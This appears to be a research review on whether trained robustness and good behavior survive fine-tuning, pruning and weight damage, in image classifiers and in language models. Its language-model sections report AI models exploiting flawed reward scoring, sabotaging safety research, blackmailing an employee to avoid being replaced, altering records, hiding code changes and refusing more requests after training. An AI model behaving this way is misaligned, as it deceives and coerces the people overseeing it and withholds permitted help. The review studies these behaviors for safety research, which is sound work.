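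Varied training images probably protect the weights partly by preventing overfitting. With early stopping, the basic network's error under attack falls to 54.6 percent, about one point above AutoAugment's 53.5. Stutz and colleagues found that early stopping also makes the loss flatter. Other ways to keep the network from memorizing its training images might therefore protect the weights about as well.

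These figures measure how well a network's resistance to attack survives weight changes, not how well it keeps recognizing ordinary photographs. Stutz and colleagues warn against expecting flatness of the ordinary loss to go with robustness to attack. All the networks in the comparison had gone through adversarial training, so the correlation doesn't show whether that training itself makes weights more or less fragile.

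### Larger attacks and sharper minima

In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) trained networks with different limits ε on the size of the attacks and measured the curvature of the adversarial loss in its 20 most sharply curved directions. The curvature rose consistently with ε, so the networks trained against the largest input changes had the sharpest minima. This seems to contradict the link between robustness and flatness.

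The teams measured flatness differently, which explains some of the conflict. Liu and colleagues looked at the worst directions. The error under attack rose steeply when they moved the weights along the most curved direction, but didn't change when they moved them in a random direction. As with language models, a network can be flat on average but sharp in the worst case. The link that Stutz and colleagues found was much stronger for average flatness than for worst-case flatness.

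Curvature also depends on the scale of the weights, as the rescaling counterexample showed. Stutz and colleagues scaled one network's weights up and down without affecting its robustness. Its maximum curvature went from 1,990 to 505 when scaled up and to 7,936 when scaled down. Across their networks, maximum curvature did not correlate with robustness to attack. Liu and colleagues adjusted for the scale of the loss but not for that of the weights, so some of the increase they saw could come from differences in weight size.

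The comparisons also differed. Wu et al. and Stutz et al. mostly kept ε fixed and compared networks that had overfitted to different degrees. When Stutz et al. raised ε from 8/255 to 9/255, the loss became slightly sharper on average and slightly flatter in the worst case. These changes are too small and mixed to support either side.

Changing ε also changes the loss itself. The simplest case is a classifier with a single weight w and an input x that belongs to the positive class. With attacks of size up to c, its adversarial loss is

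$$\ln\!\left(1 + e^{-(wx - c|w|)}\right)$$

For w = 2 and x = 3, the curvature of the loss with respect to w is 0.022 without an attack and 0.071, about three times as high, with an attack of c = 1. The weight and the classifier's behavior on ordinary inputs are the same in both cases. The attack moves the example closer to the point where the classifier would change its answer, and the loss curves more there. For examples already close to that point, the effect can reverse. A sharper adversarial loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean that ordinary behavior has become more fragile. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) studies this type of classifier.

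More recent work suggests that adversarial training doesn't have to lead to sharp minima. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, tracked sharpness throughout training. In ordinary training with a constant step size η, sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and stay there. This happens because a gradient step in a direction with curvature k multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηk. When k exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, which pushes the weights away from sharp regions.

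Under adversarial training, Feng and Paudice saw sharpness rise at first and then fall far below 2/η across different architectures, data sets and attack methods. Their disagreement with Liu and colleagues may come from the training procedure. Feng and Paudice used the whole training set for every step and never reduced the step size, whereas Liu and colleagues trained on small random batches, as most people do. Both groups kept the altered images fixed while measuring curvature, so that choice doesn't explain the disagreement. The sharpness of an adversarially trained network may therefore depend as much on the training procedure as on the training images.

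### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, is the best-known way to train for flatness with ordinary images. Foret and colleagues introduced it in 2021. It resembles adversarial weight perturbation without the attack on the images. Each step has four parts:

1. Calculate the gradient g of the loss at the current weights θ.
2. Move the weights a short distance ρ in the direction of g, which raises the loss.
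3. Calculate the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Go back to θ and take an ordinary downhill step with the new gradient.

In one formula:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L\!\left(\theta + \rho \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

If the loss along some direction is ½kr², where k is the curvature and r is the distance from the minimum, the gradient is kr. The uphill move, of length ρ along that direction, increases the gradient to k(r + ρ). The extra push toward the minimum is kρ, which is proportional to the curvature.

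Zhang, He and colleagues reported in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) that SAM alone improves resistance to attack compared with ordinary training, but much less than adversarial training does. On CIFAR-10 with attacks of size 8/255, an ordinary network classifies almost no attacked images correctly, while adversarial training raises accuracy to about 50 percent. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, training against weight changes added between two and three points to the best result. So the link from weights to inputs exists in real networks, but by this comparison its effect is small next to that of training on attacked images.

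It is also doubtful that SAM works because of flatness. *Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty* (2025) gives the usual explanation, that SAM leads to flatter minima, which also make the network less sensitive to changed inputs. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, tested this by training several kinds of image classifier with and without SAM, weight decay and image augmentation, starting from the same random seeds. The networks trained with these methods often generalized better and were more robust to changed images, but they often ended up in sharper minima. Rescaling the layers does not affect two of the three sharpness measures used, so Dinh and colleagues' objection doesn't explain the result.

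For augmentation, this is nearly the opposite of the AutoAugment result, and again the measures differ. Stutz and colleagues made large weight changes and measured the loss on attacked images. Mason-Williams and colleagues used ordinary training and measured how the loss behaves very close to the final weights. If a network has memorized its training images, the loss can look flat there merely because the network is so confident. In the one-weight classifier, the curvature falls almost to zero as the classifier becomes certain of the right answer. Augmentation makes the training images harder to memorize, so some slope and curvature remain.

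This account is consistent with both results, though neither team tested it. It means that a flatness score alone is a poor guide to whether a network will keep working after someone changes its weights. Changing the weights and measuring accuracy is more reliable.

### Damage to the weights

In *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues attacked the images and weights together in small four-layer networks that classify handwritten digits, using the gradient to choose the most harmful change to both. The adversarially trained network was less robust to weight changes than the standard one. A network trained to withstand weight changes was only slightly more robust to altered images than the standard one.

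Tsai and colleagues used a different training setup for the adversarially trained network than for the standard one, which could explain some of the difference. They also allowed every weight to change by the same absolute amount, so the changes would be proportionally larger in a network with smaller weights.

The strongest comparison comes from hardware. Some experimental chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device and multiply by passing current through it. This saves energy but introduces small errors. Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, simulated two such chips. They trained four network designs in the ordinary way and then adversarially, with four attack sizes for each design. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the networks lost on unattacked images.

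| Simulated chip | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst | Adversarial training, average | Adversarial training, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller errors | 3.4 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| Larger errors | 6.4 | 9.8 | 10.3 | 20.1 |

Tao and colleagues describe this as twice the damage, although the averages give ratios of 1.8 and 1.6. The adversarially trained networks also started out less accurate, so they lost an even larger share of their accuracy. The pattern held for all four designs. Rounding to 16-bit numbers in the simulation was not the cause, because it had a negligible effect when the chip made no other errors.

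Measurements inside the networks suggest a possible mechanism. In the later layers of the adversarially trained networks, the output was small compared with what weights of that size could produce. Suppose a layer's weights have size 10 and its input has length 1, so its output has length at most 10. If the output has length 5, weight errors of size 0.1 can change it by at most 2 percent. If the output has length 1, the same errors can change it by up to 10 percent. A layer that responds weakly to its inputs may be less affected by an attacker's changes to those inputs, but errors in its weights are larger relative to its output. This resembles the earlier mathematical example of a network that was robust to input changes because it gave a feature very little weight.

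Tao and colleagues also attribute the damage to sharper minima, citing Liu and colleagues. That explanation is less certain now that Feng and Paudice have found that adversarial training ends in flatter regions than ordinary training does. But the measured loss of accuracy doesn't depend on whether it is right.

Tao and colleagues found that, against attacks stronger than those used in training, adversarially trained networks often did better on the simulated faulty chip than on accurate hardware. But the attacker had designed these attacks for accurate hardware, so the chip's errors partly disrupted them. Earlier work on ordinary networks found that most of this advantage disappears once the attacker can use the same chip.

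Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, extended the comparison to weights that fail completely. They trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits, then randomly set more and more of its weights to zero. The adversarially trained version began to lose accuracy at a lower fault rate than the ordinary one, and the difference was clear once more than 20 percent of the weights had failed. The adversarially trained version also received five extra passes of training, so altered images weren't the only difference between the two.

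Dangarikar and Merkel also pruned adversarially trained networks by removing the smallest weights and retraining the rest. Without faults, removing up to 80 percent of the weights hardly affected accuracy, which stayed at about 98 percent on ordinary digits and between 89.6 and 92.3 percent on digits altered by a strong attack. But this doesn't show that robustness survives pruning alone, because retraining may have restored it. They also didn't prune ordinary networks for comparison.

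When faults struck the pruned networks, the results varied widely:

| Weights pruned | Accuracy with 40% of remaining weights at zero | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 31.1 |
| 20% | 80.9% | 13.8 |
| 40% | 93.6% | 1.4 |
| 60% | 89.1% | 7.0 |
| 80% | 72.4% | 17.0 |

The averages suggest that moderate pruning may help, but they can't establish this with only five runs and a standard deviation of 31 points for the unpruned network. The results depend heavily on which weights happen to fail. A better design would separate random variation in training from random variation in the damage. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) does this by testing three separately trained networks under ten draws of weight noise each.

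These faults were random, and deliberate ones can do far more harm. Dangarikar and Merkel cite an attack that flipped a limited number of stored bits and lowered accuracy by up to 99 percent.

All three direct comparisons suggest that robustness from adversarial training doesn't carry over. Two of them used tiny networks and handwritten digits, and in both the training differed in more than the images. Tao and colleagues' study is stronger evidence because it covered 20 networks and the result held for every design. The newer study by Dangarikar and Merkel found an effect in the same direction for a different kind of damage, but didn't settle how large the effect is in modern networks. None of the three comparisons tested networks trained on a wide range of scenes, and the AutoAugment result leaves open the possibility that robustness carries over in those networks.

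### Fine-tuning a robust network

People often take a network trained on a large image collection and retrain it for a new task, such as identifying aircraft. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman and colleagues retrained adversarially trained networks for 12 new tasks. These networks often ended up more accurate than ordinary ones, even though they had been less accurate on the original task. Utrera and colleagues found a similar advantage in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020), especially when there were few images for the new task. They suggest that adversarial training favors features based on shape over those based on texture.

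These results concern accuracy on unaltered images. They show that adversarial training produces features that remain useful after fine-tuning, but a fine-tuned network can recognize aircraft with those features and still be easy to fool.

In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (2020), Shafahi and colleagues took adversarially trained networks, froze the earlier layers and retrained the later ones on ordinary images. When they retrained only the last layer, the network kept much of its resistance to attack on the new task, but that resistance declined as they retrained more layers.

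Robustness survived in the frozen case because most of the weights responsible for it never changed, so that result doesn't show that robustness resists fine-tuning. When the new training could change those weights, robustness began to decline, since training on ordinary images doesn't reward it.

Shafahi and colleagues retrained a whole network on ordinary images and preserved much of its robustness by adding a penalty for moving its internal features away from their original values. Continuing to train on attacked images also works. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, a pretrained network given 50 passes of adversarial training withstood a strong set of attacks on 54.9 percent of images, compared with 52.6 percent for a somewhat different network trained adversarially from scratch. In both cases, the later training explicitly favored keeping the old behavior.

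## Language models trained on varied situations and then fine-tuned

Adversarial training alters each photograph by a few levels of brightness, which is very different from training a language model on conversations about medicine, law and music. Several teams have recently trained language models on such varied data and then fine-tuned them on something else. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on whether varied training makes a model more resistant to fine-tuning. But none of them fine-tuned two models that differed only in the range of situations they had been trained on, so the results could have other explanations.

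### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI made their training conversations by giving a language model descriptions of a trait and a domain and having it write a realistic situation that would test the trait. For example, one conversation might test planning for what could go wrong when a patient comes off a medication, and another might test the same trait with a risky firmware update. The fifteen traits included corrigibility (staying open to correction and shutdown) and plainer ones, such as fitting a lot of practical help into a short answer. The twelve domains included mathematics, music and national security. Each conversation had its own scoring criteria.

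A comparison model started from the same point and got the same amount of reinforcement learning, but standard data replaced the 5 percent of trait conversations. On new trait conversations, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the comparison model 0.406. The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests of things like deception, cheating on tasks and medical advice, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

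The trait-trained model improved partly by refusing more requests. Across a set of alignment tests, it refused 23.9 percent of requests, compared with 13.2 percent for the comparison model. In everyday conversations, the rates were 2.7 and 1.5 percent. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. The average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 of 53 tests that use real user traffic. Still, the good behavior reached situations far from the training data.

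It may not have needed twelve domains to do so, since the model whose trait conversations all came from health also improved in other subjects. On coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, for example, it scored 0.400 for avoiding cheating, and the comparison model scored 0.136. (Health conversations can still vary a lot in what they ask of a model, so this run was narrow in subject but not in every respect.)

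The gender-equality result in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* showed that good behavior from one setting doesn't always transfer so well. A habit that transfers widely helps only if it is right in the new setting. Honesty about evidence is right almost everywhere, which may be why the health conversations worked.

### Harmful medical training

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also began to give harmful and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe a similar finding from the same year by MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose models learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of their reinforcement learning tasks. At about the time these models learned to cheat, they also began trying to sabotage safety research.

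When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned the model without their trait training on bad medical advice, it had the same effect. The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
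| Model Spec compliance | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model lost 0.26 less on average on the three broad tests, but only about 0.07 less on the two medical tests, which measure the behavior the harmful training targeted. Someone who wanted a model that gives bad medical advice would therefore have got one with or without the trait training.

The broad tests measure different things. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes tests with almost the same names. If they are the same tests, the first covers harmful advice, invented facts and power-seeking statements, the second consists of questions about the model's own goals and preferences, and the third measures whether answers follow OpenAI's published rules for its models. The protection was greatest on questions about the model itself, but what a model says about itself may not match how it behaves.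 In an experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), making 2 percent of the fine-tuning examples conflict with a motive from earlier training was enough to override it, though the model kept endorsing the motive in conversation.

The result may also depend on when the harmful training stopped. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) draws on more than a million model responses and finds that emergent misalignment appears late in fine-tuning, after a model has mostly learned the new task. Stopping early often avoids it. The same amount of harmful training could take one model past that point and leave another just short of it. The trait-trained model's medical scores fell a little less, so it may have been at an earlier stage of the same decline. Jagadeesh and colleagues call for tests with longer fine-tuning runs, which would show whether the protection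 lasts or only delays the damage.

Ordinary test questions can also miss the damage. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior gave misaligned answers to 0.1 percent of ordinary test questions. With a system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) about coding, it gave substantial numbers of misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. The trait-trained model had its good training before the harmful training, not after, but it could have the same kind of hidden damage. Asking the broad questions again with a medical system prompt would be an easy way to check.

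### The missing comparison

Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the model in the table's middle column had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so some or all of the protection may come from the standard data that made up the other 95 percent of training.

Standard reinforcement learning could matter a good deal. In the midtraining study, OpenAI trained models on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions without any safety training. As training went on, scores rose on every chat-based alignment test except the one for blackmail. This shows that reinforcement learning with no moral content can change the quantities that the harmful fine-tuning test measures, though it doesn't show that the models would resist later fine-tuning.

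OpenAI already has the models needed to settle much of this. Fine-tuning the comparison model on the same bad medical advice would show how much protection standard reinforcement learning gives. Fine-tuning the health-only model too would come close to isolating the effect of domain variety, because the health-only and twelve-domain models had the same share of trait conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't report either result, or any test of the health-only model against harmful prompts.

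The subject of the harmful training data would affect the result of such a test. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice would favor the health-only model, because all its trait conversations were about health, while fine-tuning on bad legal advice would favor the twelve-domain model. A subject that neither model's trait conversations covered, such as cooking, would be fairer.

The prompt tests in the same study had the proper comparison model. Jagadeesh and colleagues began each conversation with instructions to act as, for example, a bad medical adviser. Averaged over five tests of health and mental health, the comparison model's score fell from 0.395 to 0.144 and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to about 0.336. With a persona meant to draw out forbidden answers about mental health, the comparison model's score fell by 0.211 and the trait-trained model's by 0.032. A persona that encouraged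 careful medical answers helped both models about equally, so the trait-trained model hadn't stopped responding to instructions.

On medical subjects, which both kinds of attack targeted, the trait training seems to have protected the model much better against changed inputs than against changed weights. Under the bad-adviser prompt, the trait-trained model lost about half as much as its comparison model. Under harmful fine-tuning, it lost 11 percent less on one medical test and 30 percent less on the other. The comparison is rough because the tests and comparison models differ, and there is no common scale for the strength of a prompt and of a training run. But the fine-tuning results lack a comparison with a model given standard reinforcement learning. If that training gives some protection of its own, the fine-tuning figures overstate the benefit of the trait training.

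### Near-copies, unlike situations and reasons

Anthropic has tested how training data for its Claude models should relate to the situations in which the models misbehave. In some tests, an AI agent with access to company email learns that the company plans to replace it, and it has the chance to blackmail an employee. In others, it has the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of training to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from doing such things.

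| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, good actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The near-copies in the second row worked surprisingly badly, given that every one showed a model declining to do what the test tempts it to do. To get the reasoning in the third row, Kutasov and colleagues instructed the model to think carefully about ethics as it wrote its answers, then removed the instructions before training on those answers.

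The advice data was quite different from the tests because a user, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma, and the AI only had to discuss it. Training on these conversations worked as well as training on the best near-copies of the tests, with a twenty-eighth of the tokens, and gave better results on a broader assessment of misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from the tests.

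The dissimilar situations weren't enough by themselves to produce this result. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, misbehavior was 19 percent, barely better than with no extra training. This fits OpenAI's control experiment, in which scoring the trait conversations for general helpfulness brought no significant gain. In both cases, a wide or unusual set of situations helped little unless the training also taught the intended behavior.

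Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, more directly compared teaching reasons with covering more cases. They expanded five rules either by explaining the values behind each rule or by adding many detailed subrules, with equal amounts of training text. Both versions made models less likely to take harmful actions in the email tests, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a rule to excuse breaking it. One model reinterpreted rules this way in 20 percent of cases with the bare rules, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with explanations. Both approaches therefore help in new situations, though the comparison didn't include any later fine-tuning.

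A reinforcement learning experiment by Kutasov and colleagues came closest to varying only the inputs. Their basic training conversations covered many topics, but most contained only a harmful request with little or no system prompt. They kept the same requests and added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of software tools that the model never needed. When they mixed these conversations into the training, behavior on the email-style tests improved faster, by a small but significant margin.

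This result may show that variety can help even when it is irrelevant to the task. But the test situations also involve tools and elaborate system prompts, so the improvement could also come from making the training more like the tests. Adding something absent from the tests, such as requests written in verse, would help to separate the two explanations.

Good scores on these tests don't guarantee that Claude will behave well elsewhere. Anthropic has since found that agents in simulated workplaces altered records and hid a code change.

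### Later training that does not oppose the behavior

Developers usually continue training a model before releasing it, which is a milder test of its good behavior than harmful fine-tuning. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had ordinary training on conversations and tasks. The other three first trained on documents about the constitution, and two of those then trained on special conversations about avoiding harm or about Claude's values. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that the better-behaved versions stayed ahead throughout.

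However, the later training rewarded harmlessness, which pushed all four versions toward good behavior. The result therefore shows that a head start can last when later training encourages the same behavior, but it is weak evidence about whether a head start would survive training that encourages different behavior. The versions also differed in what they had learned about Claude's character, not in how varied their data was.

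Midtraining comes between a model's first training on a huge body of text and the training that turns it into an assistant. In a study of midtraining, OpenAI gave one model 230,000 documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots, about AIs that behave well. A second model got the same number of documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third got none of these documents. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning, which was not aimed at making them behave well or badly.

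On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models still ranked in the expected order at the end. On most of the conversation tests, the model trained on documents about bad AIs did about as well as the one trained on documents about good AIs, and both generally did at least as well as the model trained without documents. On tests with agents, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly. The good conduct that the documents described was therefore not the main thing that survived. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment more prominent for the model.

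The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026), which did find that their influence lasted through later training on example answers and on preferences between answers. OpenAI's reasoning training may have weakened that influence more, or OpenAI's tests may have resembled the documents less. Either way, presenting a lesson in many formats was not enough to make it last across different kinds of test.

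### A shared character

OpenAI's fine-tuning test found heavy damage in medicine and much less elsewhere, which fits an explanation based on character. A model that gives bad medical answers could have learned something about medicine or something about itself. In emergent misalignment, training seems to shift a general character that affects answers on every subject. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues, who found directions in a model's internal signals that correspond to toxic characters. Pushing the signals along these directions made the model misbehave more widely. If earlier training has firmly fixed a good character, the model may fit the bad medical examples most easily by making an exception for medicine.

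For this to work, different kinds of good behavior have to depend on something shared. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for a shared factor by comparing 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.107, which is above chance but weak. A single factor accounted for 28 percent of the variation, compared with 15 to 21 percent in shuffled data. The tests therefore share something, but most of the difference between models' scores is specific to each test. These estimates are rough because they come from only 13 models, all from one company.

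Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, put a trained character under much more direct pressure. They taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules. Three were the usual rules about harm, honesty and not gaming evaluations. They added the other two, preferences for certain cheeses and for America, because these are easy to measure. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking the rules.

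In one experiment, researchers rewarded models with and without character training for answering harmful requests reworded as math problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82 percent of new requests of this kind, compared with 60 percent for the models with character training. After 120 steps, the difference had almost disappeared. A model whose constitution omitted the rule against harm became harmful about as slowly as the others with character training, so the delay didn't come from that rule. It could have come from a broader character or just from the extra training.

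The second experiment rewarded cheating on programming tasks. Character training didn't stop the models from learning to cheat, even when a quarter of the training still rewarded following the constitution. But on short writing tasks unlike the programming ones, the models with character training cheated about half as often as the original model after the same reinforcement learning. They had cheated less on these tasks to begin with, so this shows only that their advantage survived.

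Both experiments resemble OpenAI's result: the later training overcame the behavior it targeted, but some good behavior survived elsewhere. Their baseline is fairer than OpenAI's in one respect, because the original and character-trained models went through the same rule-breaking reinforcement learning. But the original model had no extra training in place of the character training, so the amount of training remains a possible explanation, as it does for OpenAI's result. (Khursheed and colleagues mistakenly describe OpenAI's fine-tuning baseline as matched for compute.)

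Giving models reasons for their rules didn't help much against opposing rewards. Khursheed and colleagues compared constitutions that gave no reasons, told the model that the rules bound it because they were in its constitution, or justified the other rules by their benefit to America. The opposing rewards weakened the models' adherence to the rules about equally in each case. Each constitution had only one run of character training, and a better argument might last longer, since American interests are an odd reason not to help with a crime. For now, there is good evidence that reasons improve behavior in new situations, but almost none that they make that behavior harder to train away.

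### Varied safety data and slower loss

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, came closest to testing variety itself. They argue that a behavior is easier to train away when a model expresses it in only a few ways. Each step of supervised fine-tuning raises the scores of the words in the new examples, and also lowers the score of every possible word in proportion to the probability the model currently gives it. If a model always refuses in the same words, those words have all the probability and so receive the full reduction.

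In the simplest version of the theory, take one prompt and look only at the first word of the answer. Let S be the probability that the model refuses, aᵢ the share of its refusals that begin with word i, and bⱼ the share of its other answers that begin with word j. Apart from a common scaling factor, the model's existing habits change the refusal rate by

$$-S \sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S) \sum_j b_j^2$$

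If S is 0.9 and every refusal begins with the same word, the first sum is 1 and the first term is −0.9. If refusals begin with ten different words equally often, the sum is 0.1 and the term is −0.09. The new examples have a separate effect, which depends on how closely they resemble refusals or compliant answers.

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to answer malicious requests safely, using four data sets. The least varied used a fixed template, and the most varied mixed different styles. They then fine-tuned the models either on harmful answers or on the general instructions in Alpaca. Models trained on more varied data were safer before fine-tuning. They also lost safety more slowly during both kinds of fine-tuning, even when compared with the other models at the same level of safety, so their safer start doesn't explain the difference. Each curve averages three runs.

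Another of their experiments counts against the amount of training as the main explanation, at least for training on example answers. They trained models on safe answers for different lengths of time and then on unsafe ones. Safety quickly fell back to about its starting level however long the first stage had lasted, though models with a longer first stage relearned safe behavior faster afterward. OpenAI's reinforcement learning was a different and probably much longer process, so it could still entrench behavior in a way these short runs did not.

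Huang and colleagues recommend diverse data, and their work is the best evidence so far that diversity can slow the loss of a trained behavior. It isn't quite evidence of carry-over, which would require varying only the inputs. The names of the data sets suggest that they varied the wording of the safe answers much more than the situations that called for them. The theory is also about different answers to the same prompt. In its simple version, a stock refusal learned for a thousand kinds of request would be as easy to train away as one learned for a single kind. OpenAI's twelve domains probably added variety in both situations and answers, because good legal advice and good medical advice share few phrases. But nobody has measured whether they left the model with more than one good way to answer the same question.

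## Comparisons of many language models under prompts, pruning and fine-tuning

The studies of varied training each followed a few models closely. Another approach is to measure how well many finished models withstand unusual prompts and changed weights, then check whether the same models do well at both. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with 65 models.

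Che and colleagues tested whether models stay ignorant after unlearning, which is training meant to remove a chosen body of knowledge, in this case biology that someone could misuse. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model during training with each method. One published model brought the total to 65. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, the original model scores 0.70 and guessing scores 0.25. A model is robust if its score stays low when a tester tries to bring the knowledge back.

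The testers used eleven methods. Five changed only the prompt, and six changed the model itself. Of those six, two shifted the model's internal activations, one pruned it, one fine-tuned it on harmless general text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers.

### Which tests go together

Che and colleagues recorded how much accuracy each model regained in each of eleven tests. They then used principal component analysis, which replaces many related measurements with a few combined scores. Three such scores accounted for 89 percent of the variation across the tests.

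That figure probably overstates how much the tests have in common. Che and colleagues didn't put them on a common scale first, so the tests with the most variable results counted most. Targeted fine-tuning on biology often restored more than 30 points of accuracy, while prompts usually restored fewer than ten. A combined score that mostly reflected targeted fine-tuning could therefore account for much of the total variation.

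Models that were weak on one of the five prompt-based tests were usually weak on the others, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning gave results similar to some of those tests. The two kinds of targeted fine-tuning gave results unlike those of the other tests and quite different from each other. So weight changes that aren't aimed at the hidden knowledge tend to bring it back in the same models as unusual prompts do, but changes aimed at that knowledge follow a different pattern.

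A blind check supports this grouping. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute ran their own prompt-based attack and kept its details from the rest of the team. The correlations with model-side tests were weaker than before, but pruning and harmless fine-tuning still helped predict which models the attack would succeed on.

### Resistance to prompts without resistance to fine-tuning

The next table shows accuracy on the hazardous questions for six methods, using the version of each that best removed the hazardous knowledge while keeping other abilities.

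| Unlearning method | Before any test | Most effective prompt-based test | Most effective model-side test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Representation noising | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

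Representation rerouting trains the model to send its internal signals somewhere unrelated whenever a hazardous topic comes up. It looks almost perfect when tested only with prompts, because the most effective prompt raised accuracy by only 0.02. But the most effective test that changed the model raised accuracy by 0.40, nearly back to its original level. RMU, which pushes the same signals toward a random point, was less resistant to prompts but the most resistant to changes to the model.

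Across these six methods, the scores in the last two columns have a correlation of only about 0.14. Six points are far too few to show that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated. They do show that a model can resist every prompt in a good set of tests and still lose nearly all of its unlearning when someone changes its weights. (The other two methods left models that could hardly write fluent text. One of them, a form of training for tamper resistance, held the worst score to 0.36.)

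Targeted fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt in 64 of the 65 models, and at least as much as the institute's attack in 60. This fits the mathematical result that robustness to weight changes guarantees some robustness to input changes, but not the reverse.

### What a correlation across models can show

Che and colleagues mainly wanted to predict failures under untried prompts, which requires only a correlation. They used four other test results to predict each model's worst result under prompts, and including model-side tests raised the quality of the fit from 0.77 to 0.83. Model-side tests did not consistently improve predictions of a model's average result under prompts.

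Comparing these models can't show whether robustness to varied inputs causes robustness to weight changes. All of them unlearned from the same collection of biology texts, so none had seen a wider range of situations than another. They differed in the unlearning method and in how long it had run. A method that makes a model robust to both prompts and pruning might do so because it removes the knowledge more thoroughly.

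Che and colleagues' scoring method could also create a correlation by itself. They measured how far accuracy rose, and a model that has unlearned little has little to regain. Suppose the original model scores 0.70, one unlearned version scores 0.65 and another scores 0.30, and every test restores half of the lost accuracy. The rises are then 0.025 and 0.20 on every test, so all the tests correlate perfectly, even though the two versions are equally robust when measured by the share of lost accuracy they regain. Che and colleagues gave more weight to versions that had unlearned well, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

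The 65 models are also far from independent, since eight versions from one training run have a lot in common. The effective sample size is closer to eight or nine. Che and colleagues note the lack of independence and do not treat their p-values as formal tests.

All the models came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so differences in size can't explain the correlation. But that model may store biology knowledge in an unusual way, and the correlation may not hold for other model families.

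### Latent adversarial training

One row of the table deserves a closer look, because latent adversarial training lies between varying the inputs and varying the weights. Ordinary adversarial training alters what goes into the network. The latent version alters the signals partway through. Split the network into its early layers f and its later layers g. For each example x with desired answer y, an imagined opponent adds a small shift δ to the signals between them:

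$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i);\, y_i\big)$$

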